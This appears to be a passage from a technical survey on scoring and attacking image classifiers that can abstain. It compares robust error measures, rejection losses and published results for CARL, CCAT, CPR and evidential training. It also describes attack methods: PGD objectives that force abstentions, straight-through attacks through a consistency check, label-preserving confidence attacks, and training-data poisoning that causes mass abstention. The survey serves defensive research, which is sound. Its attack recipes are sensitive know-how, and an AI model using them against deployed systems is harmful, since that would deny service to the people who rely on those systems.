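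An attacker can raise selective risk without changing any predicted labels. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly and accepts the 50 with the highest confidence, all of them correct. If small perturbations raise its confidence on the 20 mistakes and lower it on some correct predictions, the 50 accepted images will include all 20 mistakes. The risk rises from 0% to 40% while accuracy stays at 80%. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes an attack of this kind on the image classifier EfficientNet. At the strongest setting, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. The confidence-thresholded robust error would count the newly accepted mistakes, but not the lowered confidence on correct predictions.

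### Evidential adversarial training

In Sournac and colleagues' own defence, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of ordinary logits. Adding 1 to the evidence for class $i$ gives $\alpha_i$, and the probability of class $i$ is $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum over all classes. With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for cat and none for the rest give cat a probability of 91/100, or 0.91. With 9 units it is 10/19, or about 0.53, and with no evidence for any class, each has a probability of 0.10. The $\alpha_i$ also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how certain the probabilities themselves are. The classifier abstains when the entropy of the probabilities is too high.

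During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that most changes the values of $\log\alpha_i$, regardless of the correct label. The network then learns to fit the clean labels and to keep that change small. If no $\log\alpha_i$ moves by more than 0.1, no probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{0.2}$, about 1.22, so a probability of 0.91 stays above 0.74. Evidential training teaches the network to keep its answer and roughly its confidence on perturbed images, whereas CCAT teaches it to become unsure.

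To compare methods without choosing a threshold, Sournac and colleagues let the classifier accept images one by one, starting with the most certain. They plot the share of all images that are accepted and wrong against coverage, and report the area under the curve, the AUGRC (lower is better). Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, evidential training reached 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.5%, compared with 70.3% and 7.7% for the best earlier method for this trade-off. Under attack, three strong earlier methods could keep the risk to 5% only by answering between 18% and 26% of the images.

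The gain comes mostly from better ranking. Even a classifier with perfect ranking, which is always less certain about its mistakes than about its correct answers, has an AUGRC of half its squared error rate, because it must accept the mistakes eventually. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, IKL-AT mislabelled 43.8% of attacked images and evidential training 44.6%. With perfect ranking, their AUGRCs would have been 9.6% and 10.0%. They were actually 11.3% and 10.7%, so imperfect ranking added about 1.7 points for IKL-AT and 0.7 for evidential training. On CIFAR-100, however, IKL-AT did better on attacked images in one of the training set-ups, with an AUGRC of 24.6% against 26.3%.

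These tests used PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack as the main test. AutoAttack succeeds when the label changes, however confident the wrong answer is. Against IKL-AT, PGD with 100 steps fooled on average about 4% fewer of the images than AutoAttack did. But in a set-up where Sournac and colleagues reported both attacks, the AUGRC was 14.1% under PGD and 12.1% under AutoAttack. PGD's mistakes were harder to filter out, probably because it keeps going after the label has changed. An attack that maximised confidence in a wrong class, as PGD-Conf does, would probably do more damage than either, so the selective risks measured with AutoAttack are likely to be too low.

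## The view that a forced abstention can also be a successful attack

Suppose an app store scans every submission for malware and sends the apps on which its classifier abstains to human reviewers. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe how an attacker could exploit this by putting inconspicuous code in a library that many apps use. The classifier would abstain on all of those apps, the reviewers couldn't keep up, and updates would stop coming out. No wrong label would have been accepted, so the attack would not count as a success under Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarial error.

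The argument requires only that abstentions do some harm, even if less than wrong answers, and that an attacker can cause them at will, which is usually easier than causing an accepted mistake. Suppose a classifier abstains when its confidence is below some threshold greater than 0.5, and a perturbation makes it accept a cat as a dog. If the attacker gradually shrinks that perturbation to nothing, the label has to change back at some point. The two leading classes tie there, so neither has a probability above 0.5, and the classifier abstains. Therefore, whenever an attacker can turn a correctly accepted image into an accepted mistake, a smaller perturbation of that image forces an abstention. The same holds for an ideal consistency check, which abstains around every decision boundary.

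### Standard robust error

The simplest way to count forced abstentions is to treat every abstention as an error. This gives the standard robust error, the usual measure for classifiers that can't abstain:

$$R_{\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})\neq y\}\right]$$

In the 100-image example, the classifier always labels 50 images correctly. The other 50 count as errors, including the 20 on which the attacker can force an abstention but never an accepted misclassification. The standard robust error is therefore 50%, compared with an adversarial error of 20% and a robust risk with detection of 30%. The classifier that is correct on every clean image but abstains after the slightest change has a standard robust error of 100%, although it scores 0% on the other two measures.

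However, abstaining can never improve a classifier's score under this measure. Replacing every abstention with the network's best guess would leave the score the same or improve it, because some of the guesses might be right. A hospital would not want its diagnostic model to guess instead of abstaining. Anyone who believes that a forced abstention does harm, but less than a wrong answer, needs a measure that counts it as a partial success for the attack.

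### A cost that falls as the perturbation grows

Chen and colleagues give each abstention a penalty between 0 and 1, the rejection loss $\ell_{\text{rej}}(r)$, which depends on the size $r$ of the perturbation and never rises as $r$ grows. They reason that a classifier should be able to handle small perturbations, so abstaining on them should be penalized heavily. Inputs with large perturbations are harder to classify, and abstaining may be the best the classifier can do. Sournac and colleagues similarly want the classifier to stay confident enough to answer when a small perturbation leaves the predicted label correct.

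Stutz and colleagues' CCAT trains a network to lose confidence quickly as an image moves away from the clean one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the network abstained on only 1.8% of clean MNIST images, but an attacker could make it abstain on 99.3% of the test images with a change of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the budget.

The total robust loss combines the cost of abstentions with the cost of accepted mistakes:

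$$L_{\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon}\max\Big(\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})\notin\{y,a\}\},\;\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})=a\}\,\ell_{\text{rej}}(\|\tilde{x}-x\|)\Big)\right]$$

The loss on an image is 1 if some perturbation within the budget gets a wrong label accepted. Otherwise it is the rejection loss at the smallest perturbation that forces an abstention, or 0 if the attacker can't force one.

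Chen and colleagues use two kinds of rejection loss. The step loss is 1 for perturbations up to $\alpha_0\varepsilon$ and 0 beyond that. The ramp loss is $(1-r/\varepsilon)^t$, which for $t=1$ falls in a straight line from 1 on a clean image to 0 at the edge of the budget. Their definition also allows a constant loss. The table applies a step loss with $\alpha_0=0.1$, the linear ramp and a constant loss of 0.1 to the 100-image example:

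| Images | Smallest perturbation that forces abstention | Step loss | Linear ramp | Constant 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 always correct | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 open to forced abstention | 0.1ε | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 12 open to forced abstention | 0.6ε | 12 × 0 = 0 | 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 15 open to an accepted misclassification | irrelevant | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 on which the classifier always abstains | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
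| 5 already wrong | irrelevant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total robust loss | | 38% | 42% | 23% |

The constant loss suits the hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis ten times worse than a second test. Its total is lower than Tramèr's 30% because it also reduces the penalty for abstaining on a clean image, which his measure counts as a full error.

### Whether size is the right basis for the cost

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from abstaining might depend on the image as well as on the size of the perturbation. Abstaining on a stop sign at a busy junction has different consequences from abstaining on a parking sign, but a rejection loss that depends only on $r$ assigns both the same value.

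More fundamentally, the argument about denial of service doesn't justify a cost that falls as the perturbation grows. If a car hands control to its driver, the driver is equally inconvenienced whether the attacker used a tenth of the budget or all of it. An attacker who wants handovers will use as much of the budget as necessary. The linear ramp assigns a cost of only 0.4 to each of the 12 images that need a perturbation of 0.6ε, although the attacker can force those abstentions just as reliably as the other 8. If the cost measured only harm, it should be constant within the budget.

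A rejection loss that falls as the perturbation grows makes more sense as a judgement of the classifier than as a measure of harm. Anyone can make a classifier abstain by painting over a sign, and that doesn't show a fault in the classifier. The smaller the change, the stronger the case that a better classifier would have answered. The falling loss can also make sense as a measure of harm if larger perturbations are rarer, or if people are more likely to notice and remove them. A designer should therefore decide whether the rejection loss is meant to measure harm or the classifier's failings, since the two can call for different losses.

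### The robust error curve

The rejection loss may not be known when researchers test a classifier, and different applications may need different ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve from which anyone can calculate the total robust loss later. For each α between 0 and 1, the robust error with rejection is

$$R^{\text{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(f,\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max\left(\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\alpha\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\},\;\max_{\|x''-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x'')\notin\{y,a\}\}\right)\right]$$

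Within αε of the clean image, any output other than the correct class counts as an error, including an abstention. Between αε and ε, the classifier may abstain, and only a wrong label counts as an error. At α = 1 the formula gives the standard robust error, and at α = 0 it gives Tramèr's robust risk with detection, so the curve connects two measures that otherwise look like competing alternatives.

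In the example, the curve starts at 30%. It jumps to 38% at α = 0.1, where the first 8 forced abstentions begin to count, and to 50% at α = 0.6, where the other 12 do. A step loss gives the height of the curve at $\alpha_0$, which is why it came to 38% in the table. The linear ramp gives the area under the curve:

$$0.1\times 30\%+0.5\times 38\%+0.4\times 50\%=42\%$$

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for rejection losses that fall from 1 on a clean image to 0 at the edge of the budget. The total robust loss is then an average of the curve's heights, weighted by how fast the rejection loss is falling at each α. For the ramp loss it is

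$$L_{\varepsilon}(f)=t\int_0^1 R^{\text{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(f,\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

With $t=2$, small values of α get more weight, and the example's total falls from 42% to 38.4%. Under any loss of this kind, the total stays between 30% and 50%, the values at the two ends of the curve. A classifier whose curve is lower than another's at every α also has the lower total under every such loss. If the curves cross, which classifier is better depends on the loss.

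### Why each image needs two attacks

An evaluator drawing this curve has to search for both abstentions and accepted wrong labels. The formula's first condition counts either one within αε, but the second condition already covers accepted wrong labels anywhere within ε, so the search within αε only needs to find abstentions. Chen and colleagues therefore use an inner attack to search within αε for an image on which the classifier abstains, and an outer attack to search within ε for an accepted misclassification. The original image counts as an error if either attack succeeds.

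A single attack can't serve well as both the inner and the outer attack, because their goals conflict. Against a confidence threshold, for example, the inner attack is meant to lower the classifier's confidence, while the outer attack is meant to make it confident in a wrong class.

The outer attack doesn't depend on α, so its results can be used for the whole curve. The inner attack has a different limit at each α, so it has to be run again for each one. Chen and colleagues calculate the curve at ten values, most of them 0.3 or less, because they mainly care about small perturbations. A minimum-norm attack aimed at abstention could in principle replace these repeated runs, since the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier abstain on an image determines the α at which that abstention starts to count as a successful attack.

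Both attacks run PGD with momentum for 200 steps, once from the clean image and five times from random points. Chen and colleagues repeat this with three step sizes. The outer attack also searches separately for each wrong class, so with nine wrong classes it takes roughly 32,000 steps per image.

### Objectives for an abstain class and a confidence threshold

Against a network with an abstain class, the inner attack is an ordinary targeted attack that maximises $\log p_a$, the log probability of abstaining. The outer attack maximises $\log p_k$ for each wrong class $k$ in turn and keeps the most confident result.

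The outer objective is closely related to Laidlaw and Feizi's abstain loss. It can be written as

$$\log p_k=z_k-\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

When one logit is well above the others, the last term is close to that logit, so the objective is approximately $z_k$ minus the highest logit. Its gradient is $\nabla z_k-\sum_i p_i\nabla z_i$. While the correct class and the abstain class hold nearly all the probability, PGD raises the wrong class's logit and lowers the logits of those two classes, each in proportion to its probability. The abstain loss lowers only the higher of the two. The gradient stays large while $p_k$ is small and shrinks only as $p_k$ approaches 1, when the attack has already succeeded.

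If the classifier abstains below a confidence threshold, the outer objective stays the same. The inner attack has to lower the highest probability, whichever class has it, so it maximises

$$-\log\max_i p_i=\log\sum_i e^{z_i}-\max_i z_i$$

The maximum causes trouble when two classes are nearly tied. Its gradient follows only the leader, so PGD can push down one class, let the other take the lead, and then push that one down and let the first return. Chen and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth version:

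$$\max_i z_i\approx\frac{1}{100}\log\sum_i e^{100 z_i}$$

With ten classes, this differs from the true maximum by at most 0.023. When two classes tie for the highest value, its gradient splits equally between them, so the attack lowers both at once.

### CPR, a defence that runs PGD itself

Chen and colleagues' own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is the short PGD check described earlier. The correct class isn't available to the check, so it raises the cross-entropy of the label that the network has just predicted. It starts from the incoming image rather than a random point, so the same image always gets the same result. This small attack turns the incoming image $x$ into a final image $T(x)$. CPR outputs the network's label for $x$ if the label for $T(x)$ is the same, and abstains otherwise.

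CPR uses ten steps on CIFAR-10, so each answer needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, plus two forward passes to get the labels. The network can be any classifier, though Chen and colleagues use ones trained to resist attacks. CPR does not need to know the rejection loss in advance.

The check suits a penalty for abstaining that falls as the perturbation grows, because it does not abstain on most small perturbations. In the earlier example of an ideal check, with a budget of 8/255 and a radius of 2/255, the attacker could not get a wrong label accepted on the image 7/255 from the boundary. The attacker can still force an abstention by moving that image 5/255, or 0.625ε, so it counts as an error only when α is at least 0.625. If the attacker can get a wrong label accepted on the other image, 5/255 from the boundary, that image counts as an error at every α.

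In Chen and colleagues' analysis of two-class problems, forced abstentions add nothing to the curve until α exceeds 1 − 2δ, where δ is the check's radius as a fraction of the budget and is at most one half. For CPR's radius of 0.0055 on CIFAR-10, δ is about 0.18, so the curve of an ideal check would stay flat until α reached about 0.65. CPR's actual check is a short attack rather than a full search, but in their tests CPR also lost robustness only at large α.

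### Attacking through the check

An attacker has to deal with the network's output on two images, $x$ and $T(x)$. Chen and colleagues try several objectives, shown here beside those for the other two designs:

| How the classifier abstains | Inner attack maximises | Outer attack maximises, for each wrong class $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain class | $\log p_a(x')$ | $\log p_k(x'')$ |
| Confidence threshold | $-\log\max_i p_i(x')$ | $\log p_k(x'')$ |
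| CPR, ignoring the check | $-\log\max_i p_i(x')$ | $\log p_k(x'')$ |
| CPR, low confidence at both images | $-\log\max_i p_i(x')-\log\max_i p_i(T(x'))$ | none |
| CPR, label differs or agrees at the two images | $\log p_k(x')-\log p_k(T(x'))$, for every class $k$ | $\log p_k(x'')+\log p_k(T(x''))$ |

The first CPR row works without using $T$. If the network is barely confident in its label for $x'$, the check will probably change that label, and the classifier will abstain. If the network is very confident in a wrong label for $x''$, the check will probably not change it. The last row directly targets the abstention rule. Its inner objective pushes a class to be probable at $x'$ and improbable after the check, and its outer objective pushes the same wrong class to be probable both before and after the check.

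PGD needs the gradient of $\log p_k(T(x))$ with respect to $x$, and $T$ has no formula to differentiate, since it is the outcome of ten PGD steps. By the chain rule, the gradient is the gradient of $\log p_k$ at the point $T(x)$, multiplied by a matrix that describes how $T(x)$ moves when $x$ moves. Chen and colleagues replace that matrix with the identity, which amounts to assuming that $T(x)$ moves exactly as $x$ does:

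$$\nabla_x\log p_k(T(x))\approx\nabla_u\log p_k(u)\Big|_{u=T(x)}$$

The attack uses the straight-through gradient. It runs the check exactly in the forward pass, computes the gradient at $T(x)$, and applies that gradient to $x$ as if the check were not there. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that $T(x)$ is always close to $x$.

A second reason to trust the straight-through gradient is that its error comes entirely from ignoring sign flips. Each step of the check moves a pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of a gradient. If a small change to $x$ flips none of these signs, every step stays the same and $T(x)$ shifts by exactly as much as $x$, so the straight-through gradient is exact. An attack that uses this gradient takes more computation, because each of its steps has to run all ten steps of the check.

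### Attacks on availability

Security engineers distinguish a system's integrity, meaning that its outputs are right, from its availability, meaning that it is there when people need it. An accepted misclassification harms integrity, and a forced abstention mainly harms availability. Lorenz and colleagues studied the second kind of harm for classifiers that answer only when a program called a certifier can prove that no small perturbation would change the label. In all other cases the classifier abstains, and a fallback takes over. If $a$ now stands for the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains, then the system's average usefulness $u$ and average cost $c$ are

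$$u_{\text{total}}=(1-a)\,u_{\text{model}}+a\,u_{\text{fallback}},\qquad c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

The first formula describes a fast but less accurate fallback, such as a simpler model. The second describes an accurate but slow one, such as a person. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model takes 1 unit of time and the person 1,000, raising the abstention rate from 5% to 95% raises the average time from 51 units to 951. Neither formula includes the size of the perturbation, which supports a constant cost when the aim is to measure harm.

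They show that an attacker can raise the rate that far by tampering with the training data. They added a small white square to some images of handwritten digits, gave those images random labels, and mixed them into the training set at a rate of 1%. The network couldn't learn a stable label for images with the square, so the certifier could rarely prove anything about them. For one network and an L∞ budget of 0.02, the classifier would abstain on 84% of digits with the square, up from 8% without the poisoned data. The certifier still succeeded on 91.5% of normal digits, so the owner would have little reason to suspect anything.

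This attack needs access to the training data, whereas Chen and colleagues' inner attacks need only the finished model. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) report a comparable attack, carried out during operation, on an industrial monitor that checks predictions about machine wear. Perturbed sensor readings made the monitor pass 96% of decisions to people. They have no defence against this, but they point out that the attack is easy to notice. Operators who suddenly receive nearly every case will realise that something is wrong, whereas a confident wrong answer may go unnoticed. This is a fair reason for penalising a forced abstention less than a mistake, though operators who notice the attack still have a backlog to work through.

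### Quieter ways to deny service

An attacker can be less conspicuous by targeting only some inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes ACE, an attack that preserves the predicted label. ACE takes a single step along the gradient of the confidence in that label, to lower the confidence if the label is right and raise it if the label is wrong. If the step would change the label, ACE halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls the part that lowers confidence an under-confidence attack, which has the same aim as an inner attack.

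The perturbations can be very small because they don't have to reach a decision boundary. By changing each pixel value by at most 0.005, little more than one step in an 8-bit image, ACE raised EfficientNet's error on accepted images from 6.9% to 55.3%, averaged over all possible thresholds. The network's accuracy stayed at 77.7%, so an owner who monitored only accuracy would have seen no change.

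Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to select which inputs to accept. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 test images and mislabelled 0.67% of those. Under attack, with the same share of images accepted, it mislabelled 8.29% of them. Out of 10,000 test images, accepted mistakes rose from about 52 to about 645, nearly all of the 646 mistakes the network made in total. The additional mistakes replaced about 590 correct answers among the accepted images. With a fixed threshold, the same loss of confidence would instead cause extra abstentions.

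An attacker using ACE needs to know which predictions are right, which Galil and El-Yaniv regard as a weakness for large-scale attacks. An attacker who only wants abstentions doesn't need this information, because lowering the confidence in every prediction is enough.

The operator of the classifier may even be the one forcing the abstentions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that an operator can artificially lower a model's confidence on chosen groups of users, and so refuse them service while the model performs well overall. A lender, for instance, could turn away applicants from one neighbourhood and blame the model's low confidence. The operator perturbs no inputs, so none of the measures above would count these abstentions as the result of an attack. The paper proposes an audit to check whether the reported confidence is genuine.

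### Sending an input to the wrong expert

Laidlaw and Feizi's argument for ignoring forced abstentions assumes that whoever handles the input after an abstention will do well. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) tested systems in which this depends on who receives the input. In learning to defer, a network called the rejector sends each input to the main model or to one of several experts, which may be people or other models. The rejector is a classifier whose classes are the possible recipients, so PGD can attack it in the usual way.

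Montreuil and colleagues use an untargeted attack, meant to move the input away from the recipient best suited to it, and a targeted attack, which raises the rejector's score for one chosen expert. An attacker might choose an expert who is known to be weak, or one who is paid per case and shares the proceeds with the attacker.

They simulated three experts for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Each expert was right 94% of the time on the classes assigned to it, and one had only a few classes. The system's accuracy was as follows:

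| System | No attack | Untargeted | Towards expert 1 | Towards expert 2 | Towards the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| Trained to resist these attacks | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

The perturbations don't affect the answers of the model or the experts in this set-up, so all the lost accuracy comes from sending images to the wrong place. The simulated experts can't pass on a case that doesn't suit them, as a doctor often would, so the figures probably overstate the danger where the experts are people. The figures are more relevant where the fallback is another model. In that case a forced deferral can end in a wrong answer, and a measure that treats the deferral as harmless, or gives it a small fixed penalty, would miss the error.

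## How the cost given to abstention changes which classifier looks best

The dispute over scoring matters because, in several cases, applying different scores to the same published error rates changes which classifier comes out best.

### One set of results, several winners

Laidlaw and Feizi compared eleven classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. One is an adversarially trained network that never abstains, two add a consistency check to that network, and eight are CARL networks trained with one of two surrogate losses and various weights λ. The table shows eight of the eleven classifiers. Its last three columns give the weighted sum of natural and adversarial error for three scoring weights, which can differ from the weight used in training.

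| Classifier | Clean abstentions | Natural error | Adversarial error | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% | 48.4 | 73.8 | 226.5 |
| Check, radius 4/255 | 30.1% | 37.1% | 29.2% | 51.7 | 66.3 | 153.9 |
| Check, radius 8/255 | 47.7% | 50.3% | 11.7% | 56.2 | 62.0 | 97.1 |
| CARL, $\ell^{(1)}$, λ = 1/2 | 3.7% | 17.9% | 55.2% | 45.5 | 73.1 | 238.7 |
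| CARL, $\ell^{(1)}$, λ = 1 | 30.0% | 31.9% | 35.8% | 49.8 | 67.7 | 175.1 |
| CARL, $\ell^{(1)}$, λ = 4 | 45.3% | 45.7% | 13.9% | 52.7 | 59.6 | 101.3 |
| CARL, $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1/2 | 34.3% | 35.6% | 28.2% | 49.7 | 63.8 | 148.4 |
| CARL, $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 47.2% | 12.1% | 53.3 | 59.3 | 95.6 |

The last row shows CARL's most cautious network. Lower scores are better, so it outperforms the classifier that never abstains at a weight of 1 (59.3 against 73.8) but does worse at a weight of 0.5 (53.3 against 48.4). The two tie at a weight of about 0.63.

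Of the eleven classifiers, the CARL network that abstains on only 3.7% of clean images is best at weights below 0.66. Two other CARL networks lead in turn between 0.66 and 0.83, and the most cautious one leads from 0.83 to 4.36. Above 4.36, always abstaining beats all eleven, with a sum of 100. The classifier that never abstains isn't best at any weight. At a weight of 0.7, all eleven sums lie between 55.3 and 58.5, so the score barely separates classifiers whose clean abstention rates range from 0% to 47.7%.

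Training with a given λ doesn't guarantee a good score at that weight. The CARL network trained with λ = 4 has a sum of 101.3 at a weight of 4, slightly worse than always abstaining.

A designer can estimate the right weight from how common attacks are and how much they cost. Suppose attackers alter a share $q$ of the inputs, and an accepted mistake under attack costs $k$ times as much as a failure on a clean image. The average cost is then proportional to

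$$(1-q)\,R_{\text{nat}}+q\,k\,R_{\text{adv}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{qk}{1-q}$$

When attackers alter 1% of inputs, the cautious network beats the one that never abstains only if a successful attack is assigned more than about 62 times the cost of a clean failure.

On MNIST, one CARL network has the same natural error as the classifier that never abstains (1.6%) and less than half its adversarial error (3.8% against 8.0%), so it does at least as well at every weight on adversarial error. A consistency check with a radius of 0.2 has a natural error of 5.4% but an adversarial error of 0.6%, and it does better than all the CARL networks once that weight exceeds about 1.2. Laidlaw and Feizi's conclusion that CARL consistently outperforms the check therefore holds on MNIST only for lower weights. But they attacked the check with PGD alone and CARL with six attacks, so the check's adversarial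 error may be too low.

### Pricing an abstention directly

Natural error counts an abstention on a clean image the same as a wrong label. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) instead assigns a cost of 1 to a wrong label and a fixed cost $c$ to an abstention. In its two-class problems, $c$ lies between 0 and 1/2. At 0, a classifier can abstain on everything without a penalty, and at 1/2 or more, abstaining is no better than guessing at random. With ten classes, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time, so abstaining can be worthwhile at a higher cost.

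Kato and colleagues take the worst loss within the budget, so a forced abstention also costs $c$. The loss function in *ATRO* attaches a cost to abstaining on perturbed inputs, although Chen and colleagues list the paper among those that don't. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) also assumes a small cost for abstaining and studies which smooth losses can replace the true loss in training.

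This accounting changes the comparison even without an attacker. On 100 clean images, the classifier that never abstains makes 22.9 mistakes. The cautious CARL network makes 0.8 mistakes and abstains 46.5 times, for a cost of $0.8+46.5c$. Its cost is lower than the other classifier's whenever $c$ is below about 0.48, although its natural error is twice as high.

Under attack, the first classifier's cost is 50.9 per 100 images. The cautious network's cost is 12.1 plus $c$ for each image on which the attacker can force an abstention but not an accepted misclassification. Laidlaw and Feizi didn't measure how many such images there are, but there can be at most 87.9 per 100. Even at that maximum, the cautious network has the lower cost if $c$ is below 0.44. If $c$ is higher, the published rates aren't enough to tell which classifier has the lower cost.

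### Rates that don't convert

The same gap in the data makes it hard to apply Tramèr's robust risk with detection, which combines clean failures and accepted misclassifications in one count. The CARL network trained with $\ell^{(1)}$ and λ = 1 abstains on 30.0% of clean images, and the attacks produce an accepted misclassification on 35.8%. Its risk could be anywhere from 35.8%, if the attacks succeed on every image it abstains on when clean, to 65.8%, if they succeed on none of those images.

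The classifier that never abstains has a risk of 50.9%, which is within this range. CARL has a lower risk only if the attacks also succeed on about half of the images on which it abstains when they are clean. The most cautious CARL network has a range of 47.2% to 58.6%, so its risk could also be higher or lower than 50.9%. The published rates are enough to tell whether the risk is above or below 50.9% for only one of the ten classifiers that can abstain, the CARL network with few abstentions, whose risk is at least 55.2%. That network beats the classifier that never abstains on the weighted sum at every weight up to 1.16, but loses to it by Tramèr's measure.

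For the consistency check, every vulnerable image is also a clean failure if the check finds every neighbour with a different label and its radius is at least half the budget. Getting past the check then leaves the attacker at most half the budget for reaching the boundary, so the clean image must already be close enough to the boundary for the classifier to abstain on it. The risk therefore equals the natural error, which is 37.1% with a radius of 4/255, well below 50.9%. A real check runs a short attack and can miss neighbours, so its risk could be higher.

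### CCAT's refusal of tiny changes

The largest reversal involves CCAT, a method from Stutz and colleagues that trains a network to give less confident predictions as an image moves away from the clean one. They trained it on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and also attacked it with a budget of 0.4. By their own score, CCAT's error was 11.9%, compared with 99.9% for TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training.

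Chen and colleagues trained CCAT again and attacked it more strongly. With a budget of 0.4 and no charge for abstaining on perturbed images, its robust accuracy was still 75.5%, while TRADES with a confidence threshold fell to zero. They then applied the step loss with several cut-offs:

| Abstention counts as an error for changes up to | CCAT's total robust loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean images only) | 0.245 |
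| 0.004 | 0.252 |
| 0.02 | 0.994 |
| 0.04 | 1.000 |

A change of 0.02, only about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, is enough to make CCAT abstain on 99.3% of the test images. If these abstentions count as errors, CCAT is hardly better than a classifier that always abstains.

CCAT's training target can explain why the loss jumps between 0.004 and 0.02. The target probability of the correct class is 0.89 for an attacked image at distance 0.004 and 0.55 at distance 0.02. If the confidence threshold lay between 0.55 and 0.89, the network was abstaining roughly where it was trained to.

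On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, CCAT's loss rises from 0.723 to 1.000 when abstentions count as errors for changes up to 0.4/255. Saving the image in the usual 8-bit format erases changes that small, so they matter only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers to the network. An attacker limited to ordinary files has to change some value by at least 1/255, an eighth of the budget. CCAT probably does badly against that attacker too, but the first few points of a robust error curve on CIFAR-10 provide little evidence about that case.

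### Where the consistency check loses

Chen and colleagues' own defence, CPR, also depends on the cost of abstaining. CPR adds a consistency check to an existing network, such as one trained with TRADES. These are the total robust losses on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 under the ramp loss, where a higher $t$ makes it cheaper to abstain on large perturbations:

| Classifier | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
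|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, never abstains | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.292 | 0.130 | 0.078 | 0.058 |

In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues report that CPR loses only on MNIST with t = 2. They explain that small perturbations of MNIST digits are easy to classify, while CPR tends to abstain on large ones, and the t = 2 loss function still penalizes those abstentions. In their supplementary results, CPR also loses at t = 1 and t = 3. CPR does worst on the part of the robust error curve above α = 0.5. That part gets half of the weight at t = 1 but only a sixteenth at t = 4, where CPR wins.

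If abstaining on perturbed images carries no penalty, adding CPR raises the TRADES network's robust accuracy on MNIST from 89.3% to 95.8%. If every abstention counts as an error, adding CPR lowers it from 89.3% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, adding CPR raises robust accuracy from 48.7% to 57.1% under the first rule and lowers it from 48.7% to 45.9% under the second.

The difference comes from the check's radius. An attacker can force an abstention on any image whose distance from the boundary is at most the budget plus the radius. On MNIST that sum is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can fool the TRADES network on every test image, so practically all of them are within that distance. On CIFAR-10 the radius raises this limit only from 8/255 to about 9.4/255, and few additional images lie between those two distances.

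The published ramp losses are also less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues measured the curve only at α = 0.5 and α = 1 and joined the two points with a straight line. For TRADES with CPR on MNIST, this line puts the error at α = 2/3 above 35%, but the true error should be at most about 10.7%. At α = 2/3 the attacker can move the image by 0.2, and CPR checks points up to another 0.1 away. CPR can therefore abstain only if the network mislabels some image within 0.3 of the clean one, and the attacks found such a mistake for only 10.7% of the images.

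Drawing the line through 10.7% at α = 2/3 instead lowers CPR's loss at t = 2 from 0.130 to about 0.09. That would be lower than the loss of the TRADES network that never abstains, but still higher than the confidence threshold's 0.075. The 0.075 also depends on a straight line, so it isn't certain that the confidence threshold does better than CPR.

### Measuring the cost, or publishing the curve

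Someone who knows how a classifier will be used can often measure the cost of an abstention. Suppose a wrong label costs €1,000, a human reviewer costs €50 per image, and the reviewer mislabels 6% of the images. An abstention then costs €50 + 0.06 × €1,000 = €110 on average, so $c$ is 0.11. With this value of $c$, the cautious CARL network costs at most 21.8 per 100 attacked images, while the classifier that never abstains costs 50.9.

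The cost assigned to abstention holds only while the reviewers can keep up. The cautious network would send them 465 of every 1,000 clean images. If they can handle only 200, a backlog forms and each further abstention has a higher cost. The cost also depends on who receives the image. Montreuil and colleagues give each possible recipient its own cost in the training loss and consider a separate worst-case perturbation for each one.

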